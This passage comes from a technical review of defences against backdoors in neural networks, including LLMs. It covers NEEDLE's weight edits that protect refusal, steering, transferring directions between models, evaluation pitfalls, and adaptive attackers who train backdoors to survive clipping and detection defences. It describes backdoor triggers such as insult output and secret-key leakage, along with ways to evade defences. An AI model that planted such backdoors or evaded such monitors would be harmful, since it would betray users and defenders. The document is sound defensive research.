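The words that the insult direction makes most likely include "stupid" and "idiots". Those for the secret-key direction include "KEY" and "PRIVATE", along with fragments of the trigger. The directions therefore contain the attacker's chosen output as well as the model's response to the trigger, so removing them could affect legitimate text about the same things. Scores on two standard coding tests changed little, but those tests are short programming exercises that rarely involve secret keys. A defender whose model writes code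 that handles passwords or keys should test that use separately.

### Why removing the backdoor can weaken refusal

When Kim and colleagues removed only the backdoor direction from Gemma, the insult attack nearly disappeared, but the share of harmful requests that received a harmful response rose by 14.01 percentage points. The same edit raised that share by 12.77 percentage points on Qwen. The backdoor direction overlaps with directions the model uses to refuse harmful requests, so removing it also partly removes them.

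The overlap between the backdoor direction and refusal directions was measured using 100 pairs of responses to harmful prompts, each with one refusal and one response that complied. The average difference within the pairs gives a main refusal direction. Adding the three directions along which these differences vary most around the average gives a four-dimensional refusal subspace. The next table shows the cosine similarity of the backdoor direction with the main refusal direction and with the closest direction in the subspace, averaged over the edited layers.

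| Backdoor | Main direction, Gemma | Main direction, Qwen | Subspace, Gemma | Subspace, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.59 |
| Secret key in code | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.17 |
| Refusing harmless requests | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

In a space of a few thousand dimensions, an unrelated direction would have a similarity of only about 0.04 with a four-dimensional subspace, so even the smallest overlap is not due to chance. The third backdoor overlaps because the attacker's chosen output is itself a refusal. The insult backdoor probably overlaps because a model that insults the user also fails to do what the user asked. This would explain why the secret-key backdoor overlaps least, since the model still completes the task.

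The three extra directions also affect behaviour. Kim and colleagues reran 128 harmful requests that the backdoored Gemma had refused, this time deleting parts of the refusal subspace at one middle layer. Deleting the main direction reduced refusals from 95.3% to 48.4%, deleting only the other three reduced them to 26.6%, and deleting all four reduced them to 18.0%. Deleting random components of equal size left the refusal rate between 56.3% and 92.2%.

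### An edit that leaves refusal alone

NEEDLE therefore removes the backdoor component by moving only in directions that refusal does not use. Let the columns of R be the four refusal directions, at right angles to each other and each of length 1. The part of b outside the refusal subspace is

u = (I − RRᵀ)b,

and the edited matrix is

W₁ = W − u(bᵀW)/‖u‖².

W₁ meets both requirements. Since bᵀu = ‖u‖², the product bᵀW₁ is zero, so the matrix writes nothing along b. Since Rᵀu = 0, RᵀW₁ equals RᵀW, so the matrix's output along the refusal directions is unchanged.

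In the earlier example, b = (0.6, 0.8), the single refusal direction is (1, 0), and the output is (2, 1). Ordinary orthogonalisation changes the output to (0.8, −0.6), which reduces the refusal component from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE uses u = (0, 0.8) and changes the output to (2, −1.5). Its component along b is then 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1.5 = 0, and the refusal component is still 2.

The drawback is that NEEDLE makes a larger edit than ordinary orthogonalisation. It moved this output by 2.5 units instead of 2. The edit is larger by a factor of 1/√(1 − s²), where s is the similarity between b and the refusal subspace. This factor is about 1.2 for the insult backdoor on Qwen (s = 0.59) and almost 2 for the refusal backdoor (s = 0.86). If b lay entirely inside the subspace, u would be zero and the edit would be impossible.

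Kim and colleagues use a different b and R for each layer and edit only layers 12 to 34, whereas Karayalçin and colleagues removed one direction everywhere. A component that an earlier layer wrote can therefore stay in the stream. Gemma also normalises each MLP's output before adding it to the stream, which can tilt the output slightly back towards b. NEEDLE suppresses the direction thoroughly but, unlike the full edit, doesn't delete it exactly.

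Protecting each matrix does not fully protect refusal, because changes to early layers alter the inputs to later ones. NEEDLE therefore edits the layers in order, from first to last. After editing each layer, it runs stored prompts and responses through the model and measures how far the residual stream's refusal components have drifted from those of the original backdoored model. It then adds a small correction to the MLP's output matrix, chosen by ridge regression, a least-squares fit that penalises large coefficients. The correction has no component along b, so it cannot restore the backdoor. The fit has an exact solution, and NEEDLE needs no gradient training.

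Kim and colleagues tested the parts separately on Gemma with the insult backdoor and the "BadMagic" trigger.

| Version | Attack success (%) | Rise in harmful responses (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the backdoor direction only | 5.5 | 14.0 |
| Protect one refusal direction | 2.0 | 11.6 |
| Protect four, editing all layers in one step | 3.0 | 7.1 |
| Protect four, without the correction | 2.0 | 6.7 |
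| Full NEEDLE | 3.0 | 5.8 |

Most of the benefit comes from protecting four directions. The correction contributes less than a point, so a defender who wants a simpler method could omit it with little loss. Editing all 34 layers removed the backdoor completely and limited the rise in harmful responses to 2.1 points, but the model's scores on general tests fell by 4.05%, compared with 0.21% for the default range.

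A narrower edit than NEEDLE's might also work. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers* traces language-model backdoors to particular attention heads, the separate units that make up an attention component. Disabling about 3% of the heads reduced attack success by more than 90%, which suggests that only a few of the matrices that NEEDLE edits contribute much to the backdoor.

### What NEEDLE achieved

Averaged over the six combinations of backdoor and trigger, the attacks originally succeeded 99.50% of the time on Gemma and 99.08% on Qwen. NEEDLE cut these averages to 1.67% and 5.00%. Scores on general tests fell by less than 1% on average. NEEDLE also changed the models' next-word probabilities on ordinary prompts less than four fine-tuning defences did. The divergence from the original model was 0.03 on Gemma and 0.11 on Qwen, compared with 0.38 to 0.73 for fine-tuning.

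The most useful comparison is with OSFT, which also requires the trigger. OSFT fine-tunes the model on 100 ordinary prompts with the trigger inserted and the correct responses kept. All results in the table are percentages averaged over the two triggers.

| Model and backdoor | Attack success: NEEDLE | Attack success: OSFT | Harmful responses: before | NEEDLE | OSFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, insult | 1.8 | 0.0 | 55.9 | 60.3 | 45.6 |
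| Gemma, refusal | 3.3 | 0.5 | 5.6 | 12.3 | 21.0 |
| Gemma, secret key | 0.0 | 87.8 | 23.2 | 24.0 | 36.1 |
| Qwen, insult | 1.5 | 0.5 | 47.2 | 34.9 | 38.9 |
| Qwen, refusal | 13.5 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 4.9 | 21.0 |
| Qwen, secret key | 0.0 | 87.8 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 25.2 |

OSFT removed the insult and refusal backdoors slightly more completely than NEEDLE did. NEEDLE's lower average comes entirely from the secret-key backdoor, where the test gave it an advantage. That backdoor activates only when a prompt contains the trigger and also asks for code. Kim and colleagues estimated NEEDLE's direction from coding prompts, but trained OSFT on general instructions for every attack. OSFT might do much better if trained on coding prompts that contain the trigger, which a defender who knows the trigger could easily supply.

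NEEDLE's clearer advantage is safety on the refusal backdoors. OSFT teaches the model to comply with triggered requests, and harmful responses rose to about 21% on both models. NEEDLE kept them at 12.3% on Gemma and 4.9% on Qwen.

These were also the hardest backdoors for NEEDLE to remove, with attack success still as high as 15.5% on Qwen for the trigger that states the year. Comparing triggered and ordinary responses here mostly measures the difference between refusing and answering, which the edit must preserve. To estimate the direction in this case, Kim and colleagues instead generated one ordinary response to each prompt and recorded the activations for that response with and without the trigger in front of it. This separates the trigger's effect from the wording of a refusal, though evidently not completely.

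The rate of harmful responses on Qwen fell by an average of 3.74 percentage points, but one model accounts for the whole decrease. An insult backdoor had caused that model to give harmful responses to 57.0% of harmful requests, and NEEDLE reduced this to 28.5%. Across the other five models, the rate rose by an average of about 1.2 points.

NEEDLE also cut the insult attack's success rate from 100% to 0.5% on Gemma-3-12B-IT, which is three times as large as the Gemma model in the main experiments. In those experiments, the backdoors were planted by training a small set of added weights. When Kim and colleagues trained all the weights instead, NEEDLE still cut attack success to 5.0% on Gemma and 2.0% on Qwen.

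To measure attack success for the insult and refusal backdoors, Kim and colleagues searched each response for phrases such as "stupid" or "I'm sorry", so an unhelpful answer that used none of these phrases would count as a success for the defence. Their activation plots provide some indirect evidence that the defence worked. Before the edit, the insult trigger moved Gemma's features at layer 30 by about 39 standard deviations along b. Afterwards, triggered and ordinary responses had the same position along b.

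### Steering while the model writes

A defender who does not want to edit the weights can change the residual stream as the model generates each token. This is easy to reverse, but it has to be repeated for every response. The defender also needs to know the trigger direction, and recent methods try to find it without knowing the trigger or without a clean model.

*Activation Decomposition and Steering for LLM Backdoor Remediation* (Zhong, Xu and Naseem, 2026) presents CS-ADS, a method that needs no auxiliary models or extra safety datasets. It compares activations from settings where the model behaves more benignly with activations from more poisoned ones. Both may contain the backdoor's effect, as long as they contain the benign content in different proportions. In the simplest case, the two activations might be 0.8s + c and 0.3s + c, where s is the benign content and c is the backdoor's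 effect. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 0.5s, which gives the benign direction even though neither activation is clean. The defender can then steer the model in that direction.

Zhong and colleagues tested CS-ADS against several recent attacks and report that it can defend better than steering with directions estimated from separate datasets. The approach depends on the backdoor's effect, c, being nearly equal in the two settings, because otherwise the difference between them would contain some of the backdoor too. Kim and colleagues group CS-ADS with methods that use a clean reference model, but its developers describe it as working without one.

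In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) ask whether directions learned from known backdoors can suppress unknown ones. Their method needs a clean base model, backdoored versions of it with known triggers, and a pretrained sparse autoencoder. They run the same triggered prompts through the clean and backdoored models and pick the ten autoencoder features whose average activation changes most.

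Mahmoud and colleagues did this on Qwen3-8B for three backdoors. One makes the model comply with harmful requests, one makes it print a fixed threatening sentence, and one locks it until the user gives a password. Five features appeared in the top ten for at least two of the three. They then suppressed each feature in models with four other backdoors by steering against its autoencoder direction. The table gives the reduction in attack success, in percent, for the two most effective features. The last column is for a mean-difference direction taken from one known backdoor.

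| Unknown backdoor | Feature 33881 | Feature 25828 | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmless requests | 44 | 100 | 77.0 |
| Unsafe advice when the prompt names a country | 79 | 81 | 39.4 |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted by fine-tuning | 96 | 0 | 0.0 |
| Wrong sentiment label, planted by editing weights | 42 | 5 | 1.9 |

The features do influence the backdoors. Amplifying another of the five features made the model give wrong sentiment labels for 89% of prompts that had no trigger. But no single feature works for all four backdoors, and a defender facing an unknown backdoor can't tell which feature to suppress. Suppressing feature 25828 removes the refusal backdoor completely but has no effect on the fine-tuned sentiment backdoor.

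The results also do not show how suppression affects ordinary prompts. A safety classifier judges the unsafe-advice attack by whether the response is harmful, so a model that produces nonsense after steering could be counted as repaired. Mahmoud and colleagues describe steering mainly as a way to test what the features do and do not consider it ready for use as a defence.

Suppressing the five shared features does not disable every backdoor. It had no effect on the password lock, where the trigger restores normal behaviour, though amplifying some of the features broke the lock. It also failed against a backdoor that the model had generalised from its training data. The training examples paired the year 2027 with Israeli content, and the model then favoured Israel in unrelated answers dated 2027. Only two features controlled this bias, and both were specific to Hebrew text and Israel.

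### Carrying a direction from one model to another

A defender who has found a useful direction in one model may want to reuse it in another instead of searching again. Kim and colleagues cite Oozeer and others (2025) as evidence that steering vectors for backdoors can transfer between language models through learned maps between their activations.

Research on ordinary steering explains the idea. Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, propose that models with the same tokenizer and similar training data have activations related by an affine map, meaning a matrix and a constant:

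h_target ≈ A h_source + p.

The defender fits A and p by running the same texts through both models. A direction is a difference between two activations, so the constant cancels:

(A h₁ + p) − (A h₂ + p) = A(h₁ − h₂).

She can therefore convert a trigger direction b in the source model into Ab in the target model. Bello and colleagues transferred steering vectors from Gemma-2B to Gemma-9B this way. One vector made the smaller model write about dogs, and its converted version had the same effect on the larger one. Chen, Merullo and colleagues also found that transferred steering vectors can perform about as well as vectors estimated in the target model (*Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, 2025).

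Both papers studied ordinary features, and backdoors add two requirements. The target model must have the same backdoor, or removing the converted direction will not help. The texts used to fit the map A must also include the trigger, because if none of them moves the source activations along b, A can send b anywhere without making the fit worse. But a defender who can put the trigger into those texts can also run prompts with and without it through the target model and estimate the direction there, as NEEDLE does with 100 pairs.

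Transfer may be more useful for tools that take a lot of compute to train than for single directions. Chen and colleagues also transferred the weights of sparse autoencoders from small models to larger ones. Starting from these weights cut the compute needed to train an autoencoder for the larger model by up to 50%, which would help a defender look for shared backdoor features in a model that has no autoencoder yet.

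## Measuring what a repair achieves and what it costs

The developers of these methods tested them on different networks, against different attacks and with different amounts of clean data, so a defender has to run her own test before choosing one. If the attacker does not know about the defence, a sound test has six steps:

1. Measure clean accuracy, attack success and poisoned accuracy before applying the defence. Set aside any network where the attack succeeds less than 90% of the time.
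2. Apply the defence and measure all three again, along with the clean accuracy of each class.
3. Apply the same defence, with the same settings, to a network that has no backdoor.
4. Repeat the test with several random seeds, attacks, poisoning rates, architectures and sizes of clean reference set. Report the spread as well as the average.
5. Record the setup time and the time per input, next to the time the undefended network takes on the same hardware.
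6. If the method relies on a detector or on trigger inversion, run that too and include its mistakes in the result.

### Confirm that the backdoor works

Measuring attack success before applying a defence matters because the attack may already be weak. In the FIRE benchmark, Ahlers and colleagues failed to train a GTSRB classifier properly with Blind, and the attack succeeded on only 53.28% of triggered signs before any defence. Someone who measured attack success only after applying a defence that did nothing would also find 53%, and might conclude that the defence had stopped nearly half of the attacks.

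*SoK: The Last Line of Defense* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of how researchers test backdoor defences, also used some attacks that were too weak to test defences well. On ImageNet-1K, a set of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, the AdvDoor and Narcissus attacks succeeded less than 2% of the time before any defence was applied, so every defence would have looked perfect against them. On CIFAR-100, Blended succeeded only 37% to 51% of the time on the three convolutional networks, so a defence that lowers its success rate to 25% has removed about half of the attack at best.

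Karayalçin and colleagues used the 90% threshold for their vision transformers. Xu, Xu and Zhu (2026) also required 90% in *TARE*, but WaNet reached it in only 8 of 11 training runs with BackdoorBench's standard settings. Evaluators should report such failures because they show how reliable the attack is.

### Scores that hide a poor repair

Combined scores can reverse the order of two defences. The defence effectiveness rating, which the neural polarizer papers use, rewards a drop in attack success. Wu and colleagues added a second score to BackdoorBench, the robust improvement rate, which rewards recovery instead:

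RIR = ½ [1 + (rise in poisoned accuracy) − (drop in clean accuracy)].

Both scores count a negative change as zero. In the invented example of 100 stickered stop signs, defence A sent no signs to the target class but recognised only 30, while defence B sent five there and recognised 90. If neither defence affects clean accuracy, A has a higher effectiveness rating than B (0.98 to 0.955) but a lower improvement rate (0.63 to 0.93). Reporting the three separate rates lets readers see why the two scores rank the defences differently.

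Clean accuracy can also hide a large loss in a single class. If one of C equally common classes loses δ points, overall accuracy falls by only δ/C, and gains in other classes can offset that fall. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measured every class before and after six defences that retrain or prune the network. On a CIFAR-100 network with an InputAware backdoor, a retraining method called D3 cut attack success to 0.05% and raised clean accuracy by 0.72 points, but the worst-affected class lost 24 to 26 points in each of three runs. Song and colleagues recommend reporting the largest loss in any class and the average loss over the worst-affected fifth of classes.

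CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so the largest loss in any class can be substantial by chance alone. Suppose a repair changes whether the network is right on 20 images in every class, with gains and losses equally likely. The change in a class's accuracy then has a standard deviation of about 4.5 points, and the worst of the 100 classes will typically lose about 11 points. A loss of about 25 points in all three runs is too large to explain this way.

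After a feature repair, the defender should check the target class first, since BNA and orthogonalisation both damaged it. The defender should also check the other classes, because Song and colleagues found that the target class was never the worst affected in 36 of 48 conditions.

### Run the defence on a clean network

Some of the accuracy lost to a defence would be lost even in a network without a backdoor. To measure this, Xu and colleagues train a twin of each backdoored network, with the same settings and random seed but almost no poisoned images, and apply the same defence to it. They call the accuracy that the twin loses the tare, after the weight of an empty container. BackdoorBench does not allow a poisoning rate of zero, so most of the twins were trained on ten poisoned images, and the researchers accepted a twin only if the attack succeeded on less than 5% of triggered inputs.

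The tare can exceed the published cost. On CIFAR-10 networks with BadNets, I-BAU reduced clean accuracy by 3.85 points on the backdoored networks and by 5.70 on the twins. This matters to a defender who downloads a network and does not know whether it has a backdoor. If the probability of a backdoor is p, her expected loss is

(1 − p) × (loss on a clean network) + p × (loss on a backdoored one).

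With p at 10%, I-BAU would cost her about 5.5 points on average, well above the figure a benchmark would report.

Xu and colleagues also used the twins to trace a flaw in BackdoorBench's settings for WaNet, InputAware and Bpp. Training normally ends with progressively smaller adjustments to the weights, which improves accuracy. For these three attacks, the first reduction in their size was due at epoch 100 of a 100-epoch run, so it never took effect. Defences that retrain such a network partly finish its training and so appear to improve it. Three of these defences raised clean accuracy on WaNet twins by an average of 1.84 points, but lowered it by 0.78 points once Xu and colleagues corrected the schedule.

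Ahlers and colleagues used BackdoorBench's default settings, so their networks for these three attacks were probably undertrained too. FIRE does no retraining, so it cannot gain accuracy from further training, but its recovery rates could differ on fully trained networks.

A method that first looks for a backdoor harms a clean network only when it finds one that is not there. Neural Cleanse made this error in 5 of the 11 BadNets twins, which then lost an average of 2.71 points when it repaired them. The detection step in *MM-BD* has a nominal false-detection rate of 5%, but on CIFAR-10 it estimates what is normal from only nine class statistics, so the real rate can differ. A defender who plans to use BNA should therefore test its detection step on several clean networks before relying on it.

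### Vary the attack and the clean data

A backdoor can become easier to remove as the poisoning rate rises. Wu and colleagues varied the rate from 0.1% to 10% and found that, after fine-tuning defences, attack success first rose with the rate and then fell sharply. They examined the label-consistent attack to find out why. At 5% poisoning, the backdoored network already classified 99% of the defender's clean images correctly, so fine-tuning had little to change. At 10%, it classified 92% correctly, and fine-tuning changed the network enough to disturb the backdoor. Feature repair works differently, but the neural polarizer's results on the Blended attack also rose and fell as the poisoning rate increased. Ahlers and colleagues tested FIRE only at 10%, so its performance at lower rates is uncertain.

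The amount of clean data can matter even more. Xu and colleagues found that fine-pruning lowered clean networks' accuracy by 3.79 points when the defender had 1% of the clean training data and by 0.28 points when the defender had all of it. A drop in accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the size of the clean set.

Single runs are also unreliable. Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment on CIFAR-100 ten times. Clean accuracy was stable for most defences, but attack success varied widely for more than half of them. A defender who runs such a test only once could easily pick a method that did well by chance.

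Setup time and time per input should be reported separately because their importance depends on the deployment. UNIT spends most of its time on setup, fitting its bounds, while FIRE spends most of its time processing flagged images and also needs a detector to check every image. FIRE may take less total time for a few hundred images, but UNIT takes less for a long stream with many flagged images.

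### What 183 papers tested

Abad and colleagues reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences from 2018 to 2025, nearly all from nine leading AI and security conferences. They counted how often researchers followed basic testing practices:

| Practice | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| Publishes source code | about 80% |
| Tests on MNIST or CIFAR-10 | over 73% |
| Tests an attacker who knows the defence | about 58% |
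| Tests on ImageNet-1K | about 20% |
| Reports running time | about 5% |
| Measures how well the attack is hidden | 9 of 183 |

The second row appears in the review's conclusion as "only on MNIST or CIFAR-10", which is a much stronger criticism. The introduction omits "only", and this weaker version is more plausible because most papers used three datasets. Papers also omitted clean accuracy surprisingly often. About 65% of those at AI conferences and 80% at security conferences reported attack success, but only 48% and 39%, respectively, reported clean accuracy.

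Abad and colleagues tested 16 defences against five attacks, using four architectures and three datasets: MNIST (small images of handwritten digits), CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K. The 2,798 successful runs they timed took more than 170 days of computing. Defences that did well on easy data often did badly on harder data. On MNIST, NAD kept clean accuracy above 90% and attack success below about 18%, but on ImageNet-1K it reduced clean accuracy to 0.1%.

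Only Metasift, which filters the data before training, did well on ImageNet-1K, with clean accuracy of about 71% and attack success of at most 0.7%. On the smaller CIFAR-100, however, its average clean accuracy was 12.6% even when none of the data was poisoned. Networks without a defence reached between 72% and 91%.

Abad and colleagues used each defence's default settings and acknowledge that this probably understated how well several of them could perform. The failures are a strong reason not to assume that results on CIFAR-10 will carry over to larger images, but they are not direct evidence against FIRE or BNA, because none of the 16 defences is among the feature repairs described here.

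They recommend testing on varied datasets, architectures and triggers rather than many similar ones, since three datasets of different difficulty, for example, are more informative than six similar ones. They also ask researchers to tune each defence on several datasets, repeat runs, report running time and test the defence when there is no backdoor. They propose a public list of baseline results that all researchers would use, so that nobody has to rerun old methods for every new paper.

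### BackdoorBench and the limits of small images

BackdoorBench comes closest to providing such a list. Wu and colleagues implemented 20 attacks and 32 defences in one codebase and published the trained networks along with the results. Their main comparison pairs 12 attacks with 16 defences on four datasets, four architectures and five poisoning rates, and reports results for 11,492 of the 15,360 possible combinations. A defender can download the same backdoored networks that other researchers used, which removes one major source of disagreement between papers. But the 32 defences include only one of the repairs covered in this report, the neural polarizer, so she would have to add the others.

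The benchmark's other main limitation is that its largest images are 64 × 64 pixels, while networks for ordinary photographs commonly take 224 × 224. A 3 × 3 pixel patch covers 0.9% of a CIFAR-10 image but less than 0.02% of a 224 × 224 image. The best layer for subtraction or the right clipping bounds could therefore be different for larger images.

Image size and the number of classes affect results even within the benchmark. Most defences had clearly lower effectiveness ratings on Tiny ImageNet than on the other three datasets. BNA's larger loss of clean accuracy on ImageNette is consistent with this. A defender who works with large images should run at least one test at full size, even if she can test only a few attacks.

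### From the detector to the final label

A repair that works on flagged inputs may do much less for the whole system. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs carry the trigger, and a detector catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the clean inputs.

| | Triggered | Clean | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |

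Only 90 of the 585 flagged inputs, or about 15%, carry the trigger. In FIRE's hardest test with wrongly flagged inputs, 80% of the stream carried it. To match that here, the detector could wrongly flag only about 23 of the 9,900 clean inputs, or about 0.23%.

Published tests of detectors usually allow far higher false-alarm rates. *Test-Time Detection of Backdoor Triggers for Poisoned Deep Neural Networks* (2021) compares detectors at a rate of around 5%. Li and colleagues set STRIP, a detector that blends each input with clean images, to a rate of 15%. At that rate, fewer than 6% of the flagged inputs in this example would contain a trigger.

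Summary scores can conceal the problem. *IBD-PSC* (2024) reports AUROC and F1 for its detector, which amplifies some of the network's weights and checks whether the network's confidence stays stable. AUROC measures how well a detector ranks triggered inputs above clean ones over all thresholds, so it does not give the detection rate at the very low false-alarm rate needed here. F1 combines the share of triggered inputs caught with the share of flagged inputs that are triggered, so it depends on the proportion of inputs that are triggered. The detector in the example above would have an F1 of 0.92 on a test set that was half triggered, but only 0.26 on the stream in that example. Abbasi and colleagues recommend reporting the detection rate and false-alarm rate directly, along with the added delay and any harm to clean inputs.

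Suppose the repair restores the true label for 73% of the triggered inputs it receives, which is FIRE's average at the tenth image on CIFAR-10. It then corrects about 66 of the 90 detected inputs. The ten that the detector missed keep the attacker's label, so end-to-end poisoned accuracy is about 66%.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because FIRE reached 73% on a stream in which every image was triggered. When 85% of the flagged images are clean, the trigger's part of the estimated direction shrinks to about 15% of its full length. Subtracting so little would probably leave most triggered images in the target class.

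False alarms also lead the repair to mislabel clean inputs. If it mislabels more than about 13% of the 495 it receives, it creates more errors than the 66 it corrects. In the InstantForget experiments, the loss of clean accuracy implied that about two thirds of false alarms ended in a wrong label. At that rate, the system would lose more than 300 correct labels. This comparison treats all errors as equal, but misreading a stop sign as a speed limit sign may be far worse than most other errors.

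Repairing only the flagged inputs that the network assigned to the target class would help greatly. With ten equally common classes and false alarms spread evenly among them, about 50 clean inputs would remain alongside the 90 triggered ones, so about 65% of the repaired inputs would be triggered. With 43 classes, as in GTSRB, the share would be about 89%. This improvement doesn't require a better detector, but the defender must be able to identify the target class.

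### Why published results do not form a ranking

On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, poisoned accuracy was 88.4% for BNA, 86.2% for FIRE and 83.6% for MMAC. These figures do not establish that BNA is the best method, because the networks differed and so did the number of clean images: 1,000 for BNA, 100 for FIRE and 500 for MMAC. ZIP's results for the same attack on GTSRB ranged from 6% to 96% across papers, so differences in setup alone can change results by more than the few points separating these methods.

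The three figures also differ in how much of the defence they cover. FIRE's figure covers only images that a detector has flagged. If the detector caught 90% of triggered inputs, the figure for all triggered inputs would be about 78%. BNA's figure covers only networks in which the defender has found the backdoor. If the defender found 11 of 20 WaNet backdoors, as Neural Cleanse did in one test, BNA's 85.3% for that attack would fall to about 47% over all 20 networks. MMAC has no earlier step that could fail, so its figure covers the whole defence.

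A fair comparison would give every method the same networks and clean images and count the failures of any detector or inversion tool it needs. Otherwise, comparisons make sense only between methods that the same defender could use. The table lists what each method assumed in its main tests. All the methods also need access to the network's internal activations or weights.

| Method | Needs besides clean data | Clean data used | Inputs it corrects | Poisoned accuracy reported |
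|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIRE | Flagged inputs | 100 images | Flagged inputs | Yes |
| BNA | Reconstructed trigger | 1,000 images | Inputs labelled as a detected target class | Yes |
| MM-BM and MMAC | Nothing | 200 to 500 images | All | Yes |
| UNIT | Nothing | 2,500 images | All | No |
| BadActs | Nothing | Clean texts | Inputs its own detector flags | Yes |
| Neural polarizer | Nothing | 2,500 images | All | No |
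| Orthogonalisation in vision transformers | The real trigger | Clean images to pair with triggered copies | All | Yes |
| NEEDLE | The trigger and the rule for inserting it | 100 ordinary prompts, plus 100 response pairs for refusal | All | No |

MMAC, UNIT and the neural polarizer are the most natural methods to compare directly, because all three need only clean images and correct every input. A defender would have to measure poisoned accuracy for UNIT and the polarizer herself before choosing among the three.

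## Testing the repair against an attacker who knows it

Most of the results so far come from attacks older than the defence being tested. An attacker who trains the network himself can read the paper that describes the defence, run its code on his network and keep training until the backdoor survives. A repair that stops every published attack may therefore still fail against an attacker who knows how it works.

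Ordinary backdoor training teaches a network to give clean inputs their correct labels and triggered inputs the target label. Training tends to make the trigger shift every image's features in the same direction and produce unusually large activations because these are easy ways to meet both goals, but neither goal requires them. An attacker who knows that a defence relies on one of these regularities can add a third goal that penalises it and choose how heavily to weight the penalty.

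Averages over published attacks also understate the risk, because an attacker picks the attack that works best. UNIT reduced average attack success to 3.20% across 14 attacks, but Adap-Blend, the most effective against it, still succeeded 15.03% of the time.

An attacker cannot make triggered and clean features identical at any layer where the network can be split in two, because the trigger would then leave the label unchanged. But the attacker can make the difference between them vary from input to input, spread it thinly over many neurons or align it with features that the network needs. *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (Tan and Shokri, 2019) gave early evidence that defenders cannot rely on triggered and clean inputs having clearly separate features.

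### The assumption behind each repair

Each family of repairs depends on a different regularity, and published attacks already strain all of them.

| Repair | What it assumes | Evidence of strain |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting a direction (FIRE) | At some layer, the trigger shifts all inputs by nearly the same vector | With InputAware on GTSRB, even the true average shift left recovery 13.41 points below clean accuracy |
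| Restoring statistics (BNA) | The defender can reconstruct a trigger that moves features as the real one does | Neural Cleanse detected none of 20 InputAware networks |
| Clipping | The trigger pushes individual activations outside their clean range | The chessboard attack succeeded 99.5% of the time after MM-BM in one test |
| Inserting a filter | Artificial substitutes affect the same features as the real trigger | A filter trained on substitutes for the wrong class failed to stop Trojan |
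| Orthogonalisation | One known direction carries the backdoor, and little else depends on it | Blended on CIFAR-100 succeeded 53.9% of the time after the edit |

Nobody designed these attacks to defeat the repairs in the table, so an attacker who set out to do that could probably do better.

BNA, which rescales activations to match their clean distribution, depends on two of these assumptions. Li and colleagues say that in successful backdoors, different triggered inputs shift a layer's activations in a similar direction. They illustrate this with a neuron near the end of a ResNet-18, whose activations shift clearly in a backdoored network and hardly at all in a clean one. This is reasonable evidence about ordinary attacks, but it doesn't rule out an attacker training the network to behave differently. An adaptive test of BNA also has to include detection and trigger reconstruction, because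 giving BNA the true trigger would test only its last step.

### An attacker who trains under the clipping bounds

Wang and colleagues tested MMAC, their method for clipping activations and limiting margins, against an attacker who controls the training process and all the training data. He also knows the whole defence and has the defender's clean images, so he can compute almost the same bounds as the defender. In the test, he alternated between estimating these bounds and training the network so that the backdoor still worked under them. The training included a penalty, weighted by β, for triggered images that exceeded the bounds.

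The experiment used a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, with a BadNets patch as the trigger. The attacker added a triggered copy of every training image outside the target class. The table shows clean accuracy and attack success in percent. MMDF is the extension that also flags an input when clipping reduces its margin by an unusual amount.

| Penalty weight β | Clean accuracy, no defence | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, MMAC | Attack success, MMDF |
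|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 88.7 | 100.0 | 15.8 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 82.3 | 100.0 | 39.4 | 5.6 |
| 10 | 77.8 | 100.0 | 53.1 | 2.3 |

Clipping alone fails against this attacker more than half the time at the highest weight. Wang and colleagues point out that the attack also lowers clean accuracy. At β = 10, the attacker's network is about 14 points below the 91.6% average of their ordinary BadNets networks, so a user may reject it.

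The smaller weights are more worrying. At β = 1, clean accuracy falls by about three points, and the attack succeeds 15.8% of the time after clipping, compared with an average of 2.2% for ordinary BadNets. A user might notice the lost accuracy on CIFAR-10, where the accuracy of standard networks is well known, but a user with a private task has no such reference. These figures also come from one particular attack, and a better training procedure might achieve the same success with a smaller loss of accuracy.

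MMDF held up much better. The undefended network assigned every triggered image to the target class, and MMDF never returns the original label for a flagged input. The attack success rate against MMDF is therefore the share of triggered images that its detector missed. Even at β = 5, the detector caught 94.4% of triggered images.

However, the attacker's objective had no term for the margin change that the detector measures. The attacker did train the clipped network to give triggered images the target label, which should indirectly make this change smaller. An attacker who directly penalised the change might evade the detector more often. Wang and colleagues also did not report poisoned accuracy in this test, so it is unclear how many of the flagged images got their true label.

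### Reducing the average difference

Cheng and colleagues ran three adaptive tests on UNIT, all with BadNets-style triggers on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18. In the first, the attacker penalised the average squared difference between the activations of each clean image and its triggered copy. Raising the penalty's weight from 0 to 100 reduced this difference from 0.1108 to 0.0015. Without UNIT, the attack still succeeded every time, and clean accuracy fell only from 94.84% to 93.42%. With UNIT, attack success stayed between 0.73% and 1.07% at all five weights tested.

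Cheng and colleagues explain the flat results by saying that UNIT can still clip the slightly higher activations that remain. But the results could also mean that the penalty did not target what UNIT depends on. Suppose a network has 10,000 activations. Raising one of them by 4 gives an average squared difference of 16/10,000 = 0.0016, and so does raising all of them by 0.04. Clipping can easily remove the single large change, but the many small ones would mostly stay within the clean range. The penalty is the same in both cases, so it does not steer training toward the small changes that clipping would mostly leave in place.

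The attacker in the MMAC test penalised activations above the bounds, and the attack's success rate rose sharply. UNIT differs from MMAC, so this doesn't prove that UNIT would fail in the same way, but it suggests that UNIT needs a test aimed at its own bounds.

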